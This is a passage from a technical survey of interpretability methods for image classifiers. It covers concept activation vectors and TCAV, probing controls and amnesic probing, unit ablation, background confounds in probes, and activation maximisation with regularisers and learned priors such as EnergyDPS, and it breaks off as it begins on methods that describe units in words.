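If the gradient is (0.4, −0.1, 0.2) and the CAV is (0.6, 0, 0.8), then S = 0.24 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.40, so a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score (from "Testing with CAVs") is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, not its size, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores 1.

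Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Red for fire engines and stripes for zebras were among the concepts that passed. The test guards against chance results, but a CAV that consistently represents the wrong thing can still pass. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the vector had partly captured business clothes.

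### Decodable information and used information

A probe can succeed even though the network makes no use of the information. The clearest examples are untrained networks, whose weights are random. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a probe decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. On another dataset, probes on the same layer identified shape and texture with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. It is therefore worth training the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and reporting both results.

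A second control tests whether the probe is powerful enough to learn almost anything. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) applies a version that Hewitt and Liang devised for language models. The probe's real task is to predict each word's part of speech from 17 options. In the control task, it predicts one of 17 labels assigned to each word at random. If the probe scored 90% on the real task and 88% on the control, its success would reveal little about the model. But neither control shows whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

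One can test this by removing the information and observing what the network does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did so in BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The altered activations then went to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

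| Property | Probe | Word prediction, unaltered | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe could identify the start of a phrase far more accurately than the 59.3% expected from guessing, but word prediction didn't suffer when Elazar and colleagues removed this information. The control also changes the interpretation of the first row. Removing the detailed part of speech required removing 585 directions, and removing 585 random directions caused almost half as much damage.

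These results come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did. A property that seems unused in one setting may therefore matter slightly in another.

The removal method matters too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the repeated procedure with two newer, more precise methods. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the repeated procedure, so one couldn't attribute the damage to the missing property. This didn't happen with either newer method.

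Removing the information tests whether a model needs it, while activation patching tests whether the information is enough to change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers use a probe to identify part of the activations, copy that part from one input to another, and check whether the output shifts towards the property.

The simplest way to remove a single unit from an image classifier is to ablate it. In the 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues set units in the last convolutional layer to zero and measured how well the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but reduced accuracy over all 365 scene classes only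 from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept these 20 units and removed the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) likewise found that units which respond selectively are crucial for recognising specific classes. This is compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that networks performed well after training that discouraged such units. Their experiment shows that a network can learn to do without selective units, but another network may still depend on the ones it has. The figures for ski resorts also show that overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance to one class.

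Ablating a unit removes everything it contributes. If a unit labelled "snow" also responds to white dogs, setting it to zero removes both signals, and the loss of either or both could cause a drop in accuracy.

### Probes that pick up the background

The methods so far assume that a probe trained to detect cars has learned a direction that represents cars. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this assumption on 148 kinds of object from Broden. They trained each probe on the activations of a late layer in ResNet-50, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. Because such a layer produces about 100,000 numbers per picture, many directions separate the 100 pictures perfectly, and training won't necessarily find the one that represents the object.

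They then trained a second set of probes without any pictures of the object. For "horse", the positive examples were pictures that contained no horse but that the ordinary probe had misclassified as containing one. They tested both sets of probes on held-out pictures with and without the real object. Across all objects, the ordinary probes averaged 81% and those trained without the object averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

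The two probes for the same object also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Synthetic images for the "car" probe contained vegetation and pieces of road.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured the effect of the background by cutting the objects out of the test pictures and placing them on random backgrounds. They compared several kinds of probe, including a pooled probe, which gives a channel the same weight at every position, and a mask-trained probe, which learns to predict where the object is, much as in Net2Vec.

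| Probe | Original pictures | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 55% |
| Ordinary, pooled | 85% | 57% |
| Mask-trained | 63% | 59% |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 73% | 61% |

Pooling helped on both tests. Training on masks made probes less accurate on ordinary pictures but less dependent on the background. The best result on random backgrounds was only 11 points above guessing. Some of the drop may come from the unnatural edges and lighting of pasted objects, but this wouldn't explain why probes trained without the object visible reached 74% on unaltered pictures.

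The "dog" direction still contained something specific to dogs, along with whatever usually surrounds them. A step in that direction raised the class score about 70% of the time for ImageNet's many dog breeds, compared with about 50% for most other classes. A CAV with high accuracy should therefore be treated as a mixture of the concept and its usual surroundings until tests on unusual backgrounds show otherwise.

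A probe may also miss information that is present. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes on natural photographs to separate objects from their backgrounds. On pictures where symmetry or convexity was the only cue, these probes did much worse than probes trained on such pictures. The networks' activations contained the cues, but the probes trained on photographs had not learned to rely on them.

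### The cost of labels

All these methods can test only concepts for which someone has provided examples. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applied Network Dissection to chest X-rays. Broden's labels for everyday objects are useless for X-rays, so the paper had to use medical datasets with outlines or boxes around the relevant regions, which together covered 14 concepts. A box also includes healthy tissue around a diseased area, so a unit that outlined the disease perfectly would still have an IoU below 1.

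Bau and colleagues (2020) reduced the manual work by using a segmentation model to label 1,825 concepts. This makes it easy to add pictures, but a new concept still requires labelled examples to train the segmentation model, and the model's mistakes affect every unit's score. CAVs need only a few dozen pictures per concept, but without masks it is harder to tell whether the probe has learned the object or its surroundings. A simulator provides exact masks without manual labelling, but only for the objects in its own worlds.

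## Synthesising images that maximise a unit

Activation maximisation needs no labelled concepts or collection of pictures. It is easy to raise a unit's activation by following the input gradient. Most of the work since 2009 has gone into making the resulting images recognisable, and every technique for doing so also affects what they contain.

### The objective and the loop

If a(x) is a unit's activation on image x, the aim is to find

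x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

R is the regulariser, a number that is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets its weight. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method with a fixed limit in place of a penalty. They considered only images with a given norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without some limit, one could often raise the activation simply by increasing the contrast. Their loop, for small networks trained on handwritten digits or patches of natural images, was:

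1. Fill the image with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the unit's activation and its gradient with respect to every pixel.
3. Move the pixels a small step along the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

The activation of a deep unit can have many local peaks, and the loop may stop at one of them. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starting images per unit. To their surprise, most runs led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. They also tested each unit's pattern on the other units in the layer and found that it mostly activated its own unit. Their networks were shallow and their images at most 28 pixels wide, so these results may not hold for larger classifiers. Unit 55 of InceptionV1, for example, has separate peaks for cats and cars.

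Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the class scores of an ImageNet classifier, with the squared norm as the penalty. They subtracted the average training image from each image before giving it to the network. They started the synthesis from an image of zeros, which represents that average, and added the average back at the end.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score before the softmax, because the probability of a class can also rise when the other scores fall. For example, if two classes have scores of 5 and 4, the first has a probability of 73%. If the scores change to 1 and −4, its probability rises to 99% although its score has dropped. They also tried maximising the probability, and the images were less clear.

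The loop works for any quantity that has a gradient. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used it to maximise an SAE feature associated with golf balls, and the image developed from noise through circular shapes into dimpled balls. To visualise a concept direction v, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues maximised f(x)·v / ‖f(x)‖, where f(x) is the vector of activations in the layer. Dividing by the length of f(x) prevents the image from scoring well merely by raising all activations.

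The choice of quantity also affects the composition of the image. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) synthesised images for the class scores of four networks. The images for MobileNet, a small convolutional classifier, tended to contain several ladybirds or butterflies, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to a reliance on local features. Another possible reason is that MobileNet averages its last activation maps, so each additional ladybird raises the average. However, the two larger convolutional networks average their maps too, so averaging is at most part of the explanation.

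### An example with two pixels

Suppose a unit's activation is 3x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The gradient is (3, −1) everywhere. Without a limit on the pixel values, every step of gradient ascent increases x₁ and decreases x₂, so the activation grows forever and no image maximises it.

With the penalty 0.5(x₁² + x₂²), the gradient of the objective is (3 − x₁, −1 − x₂), which reaches zero at (3, −1). If we start from black and move by half the gradient each time, each step halves the remaining distance:

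| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Activation | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 7.5 | 2.81 | 4.69 |
| 3 | 2.63 | −0.88 | 8.75 | 3.83 | 4.92 |
| Limit | 3 | −1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Real pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the best real image is (1, 0), with an activation of 3. The synthetic image reaches 10 because its first pixel is three times as bright as white and its second is darker than black. The penalty discourages such values but doesn't rule them out.

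A heavier penalty doesn't solve this. With 5(x₁² + x₂²), the optimum is (0.3, −0.1), so the second pixel is still negative and the ratio between the pixels is unchanged. For a linear unit like this one, a penalty on the norm controls only the contrast, and the unit's weights determine the pattern. Fixing the norm has the same effect. Erhan and colleagues note that, under a fixed norm, the optimal image for a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's filter. In this example, a norm of √10 gives (3, −1) again.

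Erhan and colleagues also tried restricting the pixels of their digit images to between 0 and 1, which gave worse results. They argued that an image meant to show a unit's filter need not be a possible input. This is reasonable for learning which changes raise the activation. But an image with pixels outside that range is less helpful for predicting which photographs will activate the unit, because photographs have no such pixels.

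Many later versions keep pixel values in range by passing them through a function that outputs only values between 0 and 1. The images can still be unlike any photograph. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used such a function with a network that predicts brain activity from images. For a brain region that responds to faces, the synthetic image produced a predicted activation of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a portrait photograph. They tested only one photograph, so others might come closer to 0.34.

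Such large activations are possible because a picture has so many pixels. If a slight change to each of a picture's roughly 150,000 numbers adds 0.001 to the activation, the changes together add about 150. The result may look like noise because the changes need not form a recognisable shape.

### What each regulariser does

Zhu and Cangelosi point out that input gradients often have large high-frequency components, meaning patterns that alternate between neighbouring pixels, whereas photographs consist mainly of low frequencies. Two rows of four pixels illustrate the difference:

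```
Fine:     0  1  0  1
Coarse:   0  0  1  1
```

The rows have the same norm, so a penalty on the norm can't distinguish them. Total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, is 3 for the fine row and 1 for the coarse row. Penalising it favours smooth areas separated by a few edges. But a unit that responds to fur or gravel needs fine detail, and a heavy penalty removes that detail along with the noise.

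Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle pixels of the fine row both become 0.5, so the alternation disappears. The middle pixels of the coarse row become 0.25 and 0.75, so the edge softens but remains. The loop blurs the image every few steps, so fine patterns survive only if the gradient rebuilds them quickly. Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with several other regularisers and obtained clearer images than earlier versions of the method.

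Random shifts and rotations remove patterns that activate the unit only in one exact position. Before each gradient calculation, the program moves, turns or rescales the image by a small random amount, so over many steps it raises the average activation across these versions. Suppose a unit at a fixed position has the weights 1, −1, 1, −1, and the image repeats the same pattern. The activation is 4, but shifting the image by one pixel changes it to −4, so the average is 0. If the unit instead has four weights of 1 followed by four of −1, and the image has equally broad stripes, the activation is 8 before the shift and 4 after it. The average is 6, so the broad pattern keeps most of its activation.

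Random changes that are too large can obscure the property that the image should reveal. If a unit responds only to edges at one angle, large rotations would blur that angle in the image. Large shifts would do the same to position for a unit that depends on it.

Fourier parameters change what the loop adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, so one can optimise the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. Let w_k be a fixed weight for the wave φ_k that repeats k times across the picture, and c_k the number to be optimised:

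x = Σ c_k w_k φ_k

If g_k is the gradient along this wave, one step changes c_k by an amount proportional to w_k g_k. Because the image contains the wave multiplied by w_k c_k, the wave's strength in the image changes in proportion to w_k² g_k. With w_k = 1/k and equal gradients, a wave that repeats once grows 100 times as fast as one that repeats ten times. The loop therefore forms the broad layout first and adds fine detail slowly. Every image remains possible, but the loop is likely to reach a different one than it would without the weights.

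The weights are essential to this effect. Zhu and Cangelosi write that optimising in the frequency domain inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts, but their algorithm as printed has no weights. Under plain gradient ascent, optimising an unweighted Fourier transform gives the same steps as optimising the pixels directly, up to a constant factor. The random shifts, rotations and scaling they also apply may therefore account for much of the improvement.

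Researchers combine these techniques. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) uses Fourier parameters with a weight for each frequency, a correction for the colours typical of photographs and a new random transformation at every step. It also adds noise that fades over the 2,048 optimisation steps. The images can still be hard to recognise. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) used Fourier parameters to synthesise images for tissue classes. Agreement among four pathologists was 0.75 on real scans but 0.31 on the synthetic images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

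The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* (2017) addresses a different problem, that one image can show only one of the things a unit responds to. The program optimises several images at once. For each image, it calculates how strongly every pair of channels in a layer activates together, which gives a matrix G that captures the image's textures. It then subtracts the similarity between these matrices from the objective:

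Σ_i a(x_i) − γ Σ_{i≠j} cos(G_i, G_j)

Here γ sets the weight of the diversity term. The loop can now raise its score by producing a car when another image already shows a cat. It can also do so by making the images differ in ways unrelated to the unit, and according to the article, unrelated details such as eyes may appear. A difference between two such images therefore only suggests that the unit has a second role, until other evidence, such as real pictures that activate the unit, supports it.

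### Priors learned from real images

The regularisers above express a researcher's idea of what images look like. An image prior takes that idea from data instead. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues trained a generator, a network that turns a list of a few thousand numbers, called a code, into a picture. They trained it to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's activations. To visualise a unit, they kept the generator and the classifier fixed and optimised the code z:

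z* = argmax [a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖²]

The gradient passes from the unit through the classifier to the picture, then through the generator to the code. Because every candidate is an output of the generator, the results look much more like photographs than pictures made by optimising pixels directly. A differentiable renderer, or any other differentiable way of producing pictures, could replace the generator.

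Magnitude Constrained Optimization (MACO), by Fel and colleagues (2023), uses a much weaker prior. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests lie). MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and optimises only the phases. The image therefore can't contain more high-frequency energy than a typical photograph, and no penalty weight needs tuning.

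MACO's constraint rules out one kind of unnatural image but allows many others. For example, natural magnitudes combined with random phases produce something like a picture of clouds. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) therefore overstates the effect of the constraint in saying that MACO ensures that the image stays within the distribution of natural images.

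Their results also depend heavily on the choice of unit. For each prediction, they used MACO to maximise the six units that contributed most to it, then tested whether the synthetic image preserved the features behind the prediction. On one measure, where 1 is best, a vision transformer scored 0.11 with its original neurons and 0.99 with SAE features. For ResNet-50, SAE features lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.83. The same prior can therefore work well or badly, depending on whether the units are separate enough to optimise.

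VITAL, by Gorgun and colleagues (2025), guides the optimisation towards activations inside the network that are distributed like those real pictures produce. It also uses a measure of relevance to concentrate on the information that matters for the unit. Matching the distribution of activations is a stricter requirement than matching natural magnitudes, since an image with natural magnitudes but random phases would probably produce unusual activations in the deeper layers.

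Prompt-guided diffusion uses a model that generates pictures from text. DiffExplainer, by Pennisi and colleagues (2025), optimises a prompt made of vectors, which need not correspond to real words, until the generated pictures activate the unit strongly. DEXTER, by Carnemolla and colleagues (2025), searches for a prompt made of real words.

This approach suits a class such as "school bus", which a phrase can describe, but many inner units may have no such phrase. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026; not the group that compared object and scene networks) tried both DEXTER and DiffExplainer on SAE features. For one feature, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer reached 16.5, so prompts made of free vectors could activate the feature. Zhou and colleagues object that DiffExplainer's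 pictures often show something different from those the other methods produce.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou and colleagues argue that an explanation should show how a unit changes the whole distribution of natural images, and that a few extreme images can't do this. Let p(x) be the probability of an image under the natural distribution and s(x) the unit's activation. They look for a new distribution q whose average activation is at least some target m, and which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over images drawn from q, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The solution is

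q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the target determines β. With β = 0, q is the natural distribution. As β rises, images with high activations become more common.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image, and we want an average activation of 2.2 (the numbers are invented). We can either keep only images with an activation above 1 or weight all images by exp(βs), with β ≈ 1.2.

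| Kind of image | Activation | Natural share | After the cut-off | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| Weak match | 2 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| Strong match | 4 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| KL divergence from natural images | | | 2.30 | 1.51 |

This example illustrates all three of the paper's objections to retrieving images above a threshold. Most of the retrieved images only just exceed the threshold, because weak matches are more common than strong ones. A small change in the threshold can replace most of the selection. Here, raising it from just below 2 to 2 removes all the weak matches. The retrieved images are also further from the natural distribution than they need to be for the same average activation. Zhou and colleagues prove that weighting never does worse than a threshold on this measure.

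However, 29% of the weighted images don't activate the unit at all. On average, about one in four samples is therefore irrelevant, and a viewer can't tell which one from the images. A higher β reduces this problem but moves the distribution back towards the extremes.

Weighting a fixed collection has the same difficulty. In the earlier eight-picture example, the top Dalmatian had an activation of 9.1 and the dotted dress 5.6. With β = 1, the Dalmatian counts exp(3.5) ≈ 33 times as much as the dress, so the picture that corrected the first interpretation would rarely appear. With β = 0.2, the Dalmatian counts only twice as much. Zhou and colleagues show that only the top picture remains as β grows without limit. Soft weighting therefore helps only with a moderate β. Examining pictures from several levels of activation, as Oikarinen and Weng do, gives much of the same benefit without a generative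 model.

Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on points in a plane, where they could calculate everything. The natural distribution had four clusters, around (±2, ±2). The activation depended only on a point's direction from the centre, rising from 0 towards the upper right to 8 towards the lower left. They set the cut-off and the weighting to give the same average activation, then measured the total variation distance between distributions. This distance, which is unrelated to the regulariser of that name, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

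| Average activation | Distance from natural, cut-off | Distance from natural, weighting | Change after raising the target by 0.08, cut-off | Change after raising the target by 0.08, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

Weighting stayed closer to the natural distribution than the cut-off did, and changed less when the target rose. The share of points just above the cut-off differed clearly between the two methods only at the highest target, where it was 1.9% with the cut-off and 0.8% with weighting. At the lowest target, it was about 1% with both.

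### Is the maximum representative?

The objection to activation maximisation is that it returns the image that scores highest on an objective, and this image may be very unlike those around it. Zhou and colleagues first point out that a regulariser acts as a prior, because maximising s(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) stands in for the distribution of natural images, even though the researcher chose R by hand.

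In the two-pixel example, the penalty corresponds to a prior in which each pixel is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying this prior by exp(3x₁ − x₂) gives a normal distribution centred on (3, −1). Maximisation returns the centre, and sampling returns points scattered around it.

Many samples lie near the centre when an image has two pixels, but almost none do when it has many. For d independent pixels, the typical distance from the centre is about √d, and the probability of a sample within half that distance is at most exp(−9d/64). For 100 pixels, this is less than one in a million. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but even that sequence is extremely unlikely.

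An optimised image may be untypical but still informative. In the two-pixel example, the centre (3, −1) shows exactly what the unit adds, whereas each sample mixes this with random variation from the prior. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues compared maximisation with sampling from a generative network in which they had switched on one unit. The samples looked like training examples, while the optimised images looked like parts of them. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the parts might describe the unit more accurately, because the samples also reflected all the other units.

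Zhou and colleagues also compared retrieval, regularised maximisation and their own sampler on the four clusters, and their sampler stayed closest to the natural distribution. The test was hard for maximisation because its regulariser rewarded points for being higher in the plane, regardless of where the clusters were, while the sampler used the exact formula for the clusters. The comparison shows the harm a badly chosen regulariser can do, but it can't show how well total variation or Fourier weights approximate real photographs.

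### EnergyDPS

To sample real images in proportion to p(x)exp(βs(x)), Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. If one starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, a new picture emerges. Their method, EnergyDPS (energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling), adds the unit's gradient to this process:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean picture x̂₀ behind the current noisy picture x.
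3. Take the usual step towards a less noisy picture.
4. Calculate the unit's activation on x̂₀ and add ζβ∇s(x̂₀), where the gradient is with respect to x and ζ is a step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

The method doesn't require a prompt or any additional training, so it can switch from one unit to another immediately. Its samples only approximate the intended distribution, because exact sampling would require a correction at every noise level that nobody knows how to calculate in general. The method uses the gradient on the estimated clean picture instead. Zhou and colleagues also switch the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a chosen limit, which is sensible in practice but departs further from the formula.

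EnergyDPS was applied to a convolutional version of DINOv3, using features from a sparse autoencoder variant. Each activation map was reduced to one number by adding 30% of its maximum to 70% of the mean of its positive part. This made the optimisation more stable than using the maximum alone and reduced repetitive textures.

Each method was adjusted to reach roughly the activation of the top four ImageNet pictures, for 100 randomly chosen features with high activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic scores of picture quality. Four people also looked at four images per feature, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept.

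| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 |

The ratings are averages over all four people. The paper's summary gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the averages over only the first three. Including the fourth person changes the order of MACO and DiffExplainer, but all four people rated EnergyDPS highest, as did two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. Its advantage varied greatly between people. One person gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

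The comparison may not apply to MACO as Fel and colleagues designed it. Zhou and colleagues expand the abbreviation as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a method that optimises pixels directly. If they ran that method, the magnitudes weren't fixed, and the figures are for a different kind of activation maximisation.

The quality scores deserve less weight than the ratings. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell to 0.48, still above MACO's, and the NRQM score hardly changed, at 6.74. A prior trained only on faces can't be a good way to explain 100 varied features, so these scores must largely reflect how polished a picture looks. The ratings come closer to measuring how well the images explain a feature, but the images could share a clear concept that is the wrong one for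 that feature.

EnergyDPS's advantage over MACO in QualiCLIP also depended on the layer. In layer 5, EnergyDPS scored 0.72 and MACO 0.44, but in layer 25 both scored 0.43. In another comparison, GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS images an average rating of 2.90 for 100 SAE features and 2.24 for 100 single neurons. This fits the results of Yamauchi and colleagues, in which a better choice of unit made a large difference with the same prior.

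For one feature, images sampled at low activations contained green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, mostly without a ball. Images sampled at high activations consistently contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest images would call the feature a ball detector and miss its response to courts. This is a single chosen example, but the ResNet-50 channel for snow and dogs behaved similarly.

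The 100-feature comparison targeted the activation of the top four pictures, so it does not use this ability. It tests whether a diffusion prior makes strongly activating images clearer, but not whether a distribution explains a unit better than its extremes do.

EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Searching ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, but a single pass through the dataset can record the activations of many units, so this figure overstates the time needed per unit when studying many of them.

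### What the prior adds

A strong prior fills in whatever the unit leaves open. Suppose that a unit's activation depends only on one part of the picture, a, such as the shape of a beak, and not on the rest, b. The natural distribution is p(a)p(b | a), where p(b | a) is the probability of the surroundings given the beak. Weighting by the activation gives

q(a, b) ∝ p(a) exp(βs(a)) · p(b | a)

The unit changes only which beaks appear, and the surroundings still follow the prior, however large β is. If beaks in the prior always belong to birds, every sample will show a bird, often on a branch or against the sky, even though the unit responds only to the beak. A person who looks at the samples will probably call the unit a bird detector. The problem of the bird on the branch therefore also occurs in images made specifically to explain the unit.

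A prior can also exclude the right answer, because if p(x) is zero for some kind of image, q(x) is zero too, however strongly that image would activate the unit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss patterns that matter to the network but don't look natural. For example, a classifier that relies on a faint texture might appear to rely on the ordinary objects that have that texture.

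Bladon and Bent avoided generators and diffusion models because, if a generator trained on faces produces a face, the cause may be the generator and not the unit. They used no learned prior over images, and their images for the face region still contained eyes, noses and jaws. This is better evidence that the network responds to these shapes. However, the images were much harder to read, and those for a region that responds to places showed only straight lines.

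In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second objective to EnergyDPS, similarity to a text prompt about a great white shark, and compared samples with almost the same activation of the original feature, between 16.1 and 17.7. As the similarity to the prompt increased from 4 to 41, the content of the pictures changed markedly. Many different pictures can therefore activate the feature equally well, and the method's other biases determine which of them it produces. Zhou and colleagues present this as a warning against mixing in text prompts, but it applies to image priors too, since log p(x) is a second term alongside βs(x).

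The samples depend on the feature as well as the prior. Zhou and colleagues measured how far guided samples for one feature had moved from unguided ones, using KID, a distance between sets of images. Two unguided sets differed by 0.32, while guided sets with average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2 differed from the unguided set by 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7. These distances can't show which parts of a given picture the feature accounts for.

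Comparing images made with different priors can help separate the features a unit responds to from those the prior adds. If a beak appears both in an image made with only Fourier weights and random shifts and in one from a diffusion model, but the bird's body appears only in the latter, the body probably comes from the prior. The method with the weaker prior might also have missed the body because it stopped at a local peak. Covering the body in the diffusion image and measuring the activation again would distinguish these explanations. If the activation barely falls, the body wasn't necessary to activate the unit.

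## Describing a unit in words and checking the description

A layer can contain thousands of units, and few people would look through a gallery for each of them. A written label such as "spotted fur" is quicker to read and easier to search. It also predicts which images will activate the unit, so someone who has never seen the unit's top-activating images can test the label by finding or making pictures that fit it and measuring the unit's activation on them. The words can come from a fixed list, a captioning model, or repeated guesses that a program tests on the unit.

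### Matching activations to a word list

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use CLIP in place of labelled pictures. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a vector, and the inner product of two such vectors is large when the phrase suits the picture. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate this inner product for every picture in a collection and every word on a list, usually 20,000 common English words.
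2. Record the unit's mean activation on each picture.
3. Choose the word whose inner products across the pictures best match the unit's activations.

The result depends heavily on how one measures the match. Cosine similarity performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that hardly activate the unit. A better score compares how well a word t fits the set B of top-activating images with how well it fits pictures in general:

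log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.2 for the top images and 0.1 for all images, while "Dalmatian" has 0.1 and 0.001. "Animal" fits the top images better, but with λ = 1 it scores log 2 ≈ 0.7 and "Dalmatian" scores log 100 ≈ 4.6. The second term therefore prevents the method from always choosing general words. Oikarinen and Weng obtained their best results with a version called SoftWPMI, which gives each image a probability of belonging to B instead of using a sharp cut-off.

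CLIP-Dissect can label five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes, but it can only choose labels from a given list of words. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the list matters on the output layer, where the correct label for each unit is the name of its class. They used a language model to score the similarity between the chosen words and the class names, with similar phrases scoring near 1. The average score was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 and 0.97 with a list of the class names themselves. For inner units, nobody knows the right list in advance. The labels were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

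### Captioning the top images

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) introduced MILAN, which generates its own phrases. For each of many units, people described what the 15 images that activated it most had in common, with everything outside the activating regions masked. This produced over 50,000 descriptions, according to *DeViL* (2023), and Hernandez and colleagues trained a captioning model on them. For a new unit, MILAN searches for the description that maximizes the score above with λ = 1.

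MILAN's phrases can be close to human ones without meaning the same thing. For one unit in the fifth layer of AlexNet, a person wrote "green animals and plants" and MILAN generated "Grass". If the person is right, a green frog should activate the unit, but someone relying on MILAN's label would not expect it to.

Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) by Bai and colleagues, requires no training. It adds crops of the activating regions to the collection of pictures, captions the images that activate the unit most, and has a GPT model summarise the captions into several candidate labels. It then generates images from each candidate and keeps the one whose images activate the unit most. This step can reject a bad candidate, but DnD doesn't use the result to write a better one.

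Both methods describe only the top-ranked images, and captions lose some of what those images show. In the RecSAEI tests on DINOv3, captions were less useful than the images.

### Proposing a label, testing it and revising it

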